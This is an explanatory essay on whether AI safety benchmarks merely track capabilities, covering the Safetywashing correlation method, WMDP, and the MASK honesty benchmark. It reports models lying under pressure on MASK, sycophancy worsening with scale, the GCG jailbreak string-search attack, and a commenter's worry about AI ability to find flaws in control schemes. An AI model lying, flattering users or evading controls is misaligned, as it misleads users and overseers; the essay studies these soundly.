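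*Safety isn't safety without a social model* rejects the division more completely, arguing that advances in safety and alignment "almost always" shorten the time to powerful AI. Its examples include interpretability, another name for work on transparency, because developers who understand their models can build new ones faster. The defender could not name a leading model that owed its gain in accuracy to interpretability. That is a fair reply about the record up to early 2023, but it is weak evidence of what more successful interpretability work would do.

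*What just happened?* argues that the boundary between alignment and capabilities research has gradually eroded because of motivated reasoning, especially inside AI companies. "Differentially advancing alignment" is hard to tell apart from goals such as buying time for later work or "preventing overhangs" (avoiding a build-up of unused capability that people could suddenly exploit later). Christiano's worry about abrupt progress is an argument of this kind. It may be correct, but it would also be convenient for someone who wanted to build stronger models anyway.

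### Philosophy again

In 2026 the dispute returned to a question raised earlier by value clarification, whether researchers can make models better at philosophy without making them better at everything else. By then the hope was that AI systems would do much of the alignment research, and some researchers wanted to speed up the abilities this would need. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues against this because models reason badly about messy concepts and do poorly on tasks where nobody can check the answer, and both weaknesses hold back AI research in general as well as safety research. The post also argues that trust will probably be a bigger obstacle than skill, since people can hand over alignment research only to a system they believe is aligned.

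As evidence of spillover, it cites models that trained on logic problems and then improved at unrelated mathematics. A commenter who had worked on a decision-theory dataset replied that training on one kind of task usually doesn't carry over very far. During that work, the commenter had seen models justify a choice by asserting that 0 is greater than 1, though they didn't seem to make such errors in other mathematics. A few examples might teach such a model to use arithmetic in philosophy without improving its arithmetic in general. The commenter compared this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with few living speakers, which would make it much better at debating ethics in Ainu but not much better at debating ethics in general.

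They disagreed less about new training techniques, which both expected to spread to other uses. The commenter therefore preferred to make datasets, such as recordings of philosophers' discussions. One could test much of this by training a model on such a dataset and measuring its performance on AI research tasks, but they argued mostly from analogies, anecdotes and results from other domains.

The commenter was not very worried about general capabilities, because AI companies already work so hard on them that outsiders can add little. The commenter worried more about abilities that would help an AI take over and that no company is trying to train, such as finding flaws in the schemes people use to control it. Safety researchers could have a large effect on those abilities. Such an ability might barely affect a measurement of general capabilities, and researchers filling out the x-risk sheet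 would be most likely to mention it at question 10, if they thought of it.

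## How the 2024 paper turned the test into a statistic

The x-risk sheet leaves researchers to judge their own work, mostly in words. Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, proposed a calculation instead in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their title refers to presenting gains in capabilities as gains in safety, which is easy to do with a benchmark if ordinary progress raises its scores. They therefore checked whether more capable models score higher on common safety benchmarks.

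### From scores to a correlation

The 2024 paper starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical questions) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). The benchmarks have different scales, so the paper normalizes each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

They then reduced each model's twelve numbers to one. Imagine each model as a point in a space with twelve axes, one per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this direction runs roughly from weak models to strong ones. A model's position along it is its capabilities score:

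Capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's normalized score on the first benchmark, and so on. The weights w₁ to w₁₂ define the direction. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B Instruct 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat −7.56.

They did this separately for 27 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. The component captured 78.3% of the variance in scores among base models and 70.8% among chat models.

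The last step compares this score with a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer:

Capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation of capabilities score and safety score, across models

Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models. If no two models tie, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. For example, if five hypothetical models, listed from least to most capable, have safety ranks of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, the two ranks differ by one for four models and match for the fifth. Σd² is therefore 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

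Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, and found an average of 67.5% between pairs of their own capability benchmarks. The cutoff is a convention, but a sensible one for a sample of this size. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in twenty. The method can therefore distinguish 80% from 20%, but not 28% from 45%. Many of the models also belong to the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller.

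As a check, the 2024 paper also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, for the 21 of the 26 chat models where that figure could be found or estimated. The results were mostly similar.

### The 2022 judgements and the 2024 results

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capabilities. The table compares some of the results for chat models with the judgements Hendrycks and his co-authors had made two years earlier.

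| Area | Judgement in 2022 | Benchmark or metric in 2024 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Users prefer smarter models, so this work raises capabilities | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy is a capability; work on calibration and honesty | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Calibration | Separate, but avoid the Brier score | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| | | Brier score | 95.5% |
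| Ethics | Worth pursuing with models' existing abilities | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| | | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Robustness | General progress helps very little | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | | GCG | −28.4% |

The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU, not with the capabilities score. RMS calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score is the square of this gap plus a "refinement" term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. The two perfectly calibrated models described earlier have a gap of zero, so their Brier scores equal their refinement terms, which are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

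The results largely supported the judgements about preferences, truthfulness and calibration. Whether they supported those about ethics and robustness depended on the benchmark. ETHICS tests whether a model recognizes moral considerations in everyday situations, while MACHIAVELLI records how it behaves in text adventure games. People wrote the questions in ANLI to fool the language models of the time, and newer models answer more of them correctly. GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies.

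The test's result can also change over time, as it did for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In 2021, larger models tended to do worse on it, but by 2024 they tended to do better.

Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments are not a reliable way to tell whether an area of safety research is separate from capabilities. For most areas, they listed plausible arguments on both sides and then reported the correlation. They suggested that tests of moral knowledge track capabilities while tests of behaviour do not, but warned against relying on such distinctions without measuring. This is a problem for the x-risk sheet, which consists largely of verbal arguments.

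The table supports this conclusion less than the 2024 paper suggests. The 2022 judgements also relied on verbal arguments, and several were right. The paired arguments show that people can argue either side, but not how well a careful person would forecast the correlations. Measurement also has gaps. The 2024 paper left out anomaly detection, the main example in 2022, along with transparency and trojans, on the grounds that these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

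### Judging a benchmark instead of a method

Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked how a new safety method affects a model. The 2024 statistic describes a benchmark across many existing models, and it cannot show whether a particular method works.

Suppose someone invents a method that adds 10 points to the safety score of each of the five models and doesn't change their capabilities. This is a clear gain by the 2022 test, but the order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 0.8. A benchmark that tracks capabilities closely can therefore still show a real improvement in safety if researchers compare each model's scores with and without the method.

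The statistic also shows only whether general progress raises a safety score, which is close to the subject of question 14 of the x-risk sheet, not whether safety work raises general capabilities, which is the externality that gave the test its name. Despite the low correlation for GCG, a new training method could improve both a model's resistance to GCG and its reasoning.

Ren and colleagues accepted that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, but they objected that norms like holding the model fixed don't last. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images, for instance, used metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Another example is BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions contain enough information to answer them. Its creators included these questions as a check on ordinary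 question answering, and scores on them have a capabilities correlation of 76.8%, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety metric. If a benchmark's score already excludes capabilities, it depends less on researchers following such norms.

This is a good reason to prefer such benchmarks when they exist, but not to ignore a gain on a correlated benchmark when the comparison is sound. Sound comparisons take care. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, studied how training a finished model further for a particular task affects its safety. They argue that researchers should set a capability goal for the task before comparing safety methods, because otherwise the training settings are arbitrary. Some of their models learned to answer multiple-choice questions so thoroughly that they also answered dangerous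 requests with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety.

Readers of the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), raised two further problems. One reader, shash42, pointed out that the correlation depends as much on the models in the sample as on the benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by adding models with strong safety training to the sample. The effect can be large in a small sample. If only the least capable of the five invented models gets safety training and moves to first place in safety, the correlation falls from 0.8 to −0.1.

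The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations might not persist for stronger models or new safety techniques, and thought the method made most sense for comparing models built with similar techniques. The authors hope that some correlations will rise, because ideally researchers would find training methods that improve safety properties along with capabilities, and could then move on to other problems. A high correlation may therefore mean either that a benchmark never measured safety or that safety researchers have succeeded.

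The other reader, nostalgebraist, asked about the size of the effect. Rank correlation is the same whether the most capable model leads by 40 points or by half a point, but nobody could present a half-point lead as a breakthrough. The paper mentions the slope of the trend in a diagram but doesn't use it in the method. adamk accepted that reporting how much scores vary across models would be more natural.

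A low correlation makes it less likely that a higher score comes from general progress, but it does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

### Strong negative correlations

WMDP had the strongest negative capabilities correlations, at −87.5% for biosecurity, −81.1% for chemical security and −86.0% for cybersecurity. It is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer of them correctly.

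WMDP's negative correlations count as low under the 40% rule, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is not prone to safetywashing. They are right in the sense that a company can't raise its score by building a bigger model. But a correlation of −87.5% is as strong as one of 87.5%. WMDP measures knowledge with the scale reversed, so a model with no knowledge gets an excellent score. A method can therefore look good by making the model worse, as with the trend line in the 2022 test.

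WMDP is meant for testing methods such as unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest. To judge whether a method does this, researchers need to measure the model's general capabilities before and after, so they again need the two measurements from 2022. The negative correlation is still useful as a warning that the hazard will grow if nobody acts. Sycophancy, or repeating a user's opinion back, had a correlation of −66.8%, so it too got worse in more capable models.

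### MASK and the measurement of honesty

The 2024 paper recommended that creators of safety benchmarks report the capabilities correlation and look for properties that don't correlate with capabilities. It also asked developers not to claim improved safety without differential progress, and to reassess benchmarks as training techniques change. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, took this approach and set out to measure honesty without also measuring knowledge.

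MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable statement, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the statement neutrally several times to establish what it believes. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for instance by telling it a fact privately while encouraging it to tell the user something else. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to. If the reply under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie, even if the belief was wrong. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie.

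Across 27 models tested on MASK, training compute correlated at 87.3% with the accuracy of beliefs and at −59.9% with honesty. MASK therefore separates the two much better than TruthfulQA does. Ren and colleagues also raised Llama-2-13B's honesty on MASK by 8.8 points by instructing it to be truthful, and by 13.1 points by changing its internal representations.

The negative correlation should be read with caution because a model can also score well by evading questions or having no stable beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples and so scored 86.9%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and scored 73.4%. But the small model answered honestly in only 13.9% of examples, against 47.6% for Claude. In the remaining 73%, it evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. When the researchers excluded examples without a belief, the negative correlation weakened.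 When they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, they found no correlation. In a forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote that they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but were not confident that it gets worse.

Later scores vary widely among capable models. On Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3% and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 44.5%. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for most of the other models it compares. Differences this large suggest that developers' training choices matter a great deal. If most developers start training for honesty, the newest models may also become the most honest, which would raise MASK's correlation with capabilities even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

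Researchers can also use MASK to judge a method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. The best version raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The model was the same throughout, so greater scale can't explain the gain. The full 2022 test would also require comparing this gain with the change in the model's general capabilities.

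### Newer models and other benchmarks

The models in the 2024 sample are very old now, but the general pattern has lasted. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies the same analysis to recent models' scores on twelve benchmarks, some of which test economically useful work, and finds that the first principal component captures 79.4% of the variance. It also finds that the data are equally consistent with a single underlying ability and with several abilities that improve together over time. The second possibility matters for safety benchmarks because a safety property that improved over the same years for unrelated reasons would also correlate with the capabilities score.

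The closest thing to a large replication is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of the analysis. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

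The 2024 paper also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. Its test for mislabelled benchmarks ignored the sign of a correlation, so a benchmark with a strong negative correlation, like WMDP, would count as closely related to capabilities.

Some low correlations may also be due to the format of the benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format was a better predictor than its concept of which other benchmarks it resembled, and that tests in which a language model grades free-form answers tended to group together. Jailbreak tests such as GCG are usually graded this way, while most of the twelve capability benchmarks from 2024 have fixed answers. Format can't be the full explanation, since a language model also grades MT-Bench,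 which correlated at 78.7%. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies subtract the part of each score that the first principal component predicts. This would resemble the "gain beyond the trend" in the 2022 test, applied to benchmarks.

Results can also depend heavily on the metric and the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly passes, had a 16% correlation. With only the first nine models, specificity's correlation had been 85%, and a researcher who stopped there would have called it a measure of capabilities. Even with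 a low correlation, specificity isn't a sufficient measure, because a model can get a perfect score by calling every record safe. F1 can be gamed in the opposite way, since always answering "unsafe" earns 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

Researchers must also choose how to measure capabilities. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave unsafely as agents, uses ratings from LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, as its measure of general capability. It reports a correlation of only about 10% between these ratings and safety. In 2024, Ren and colleagues treated the same site, then called LMSYS Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and found that it had a capabilities correlation of 62.1%. The 10% figure is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the figures from Ren and colleagues because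 the two papers measure capabilities differently.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) introduces a measure of how honest models are about the limits of their knowledge, but the researchers couldn't properly check how it related to capabilities. Fourteen models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on the honesty measure. The accompanying capability test was so easy that the models passed 95.8% of the paired questions, and the remaining differences looked like noise, so the researchers declined to report a correlation. They also decided against using published scores from harder benchmarks, because some models had no matching results and others had been run with extra reasoning or tools.
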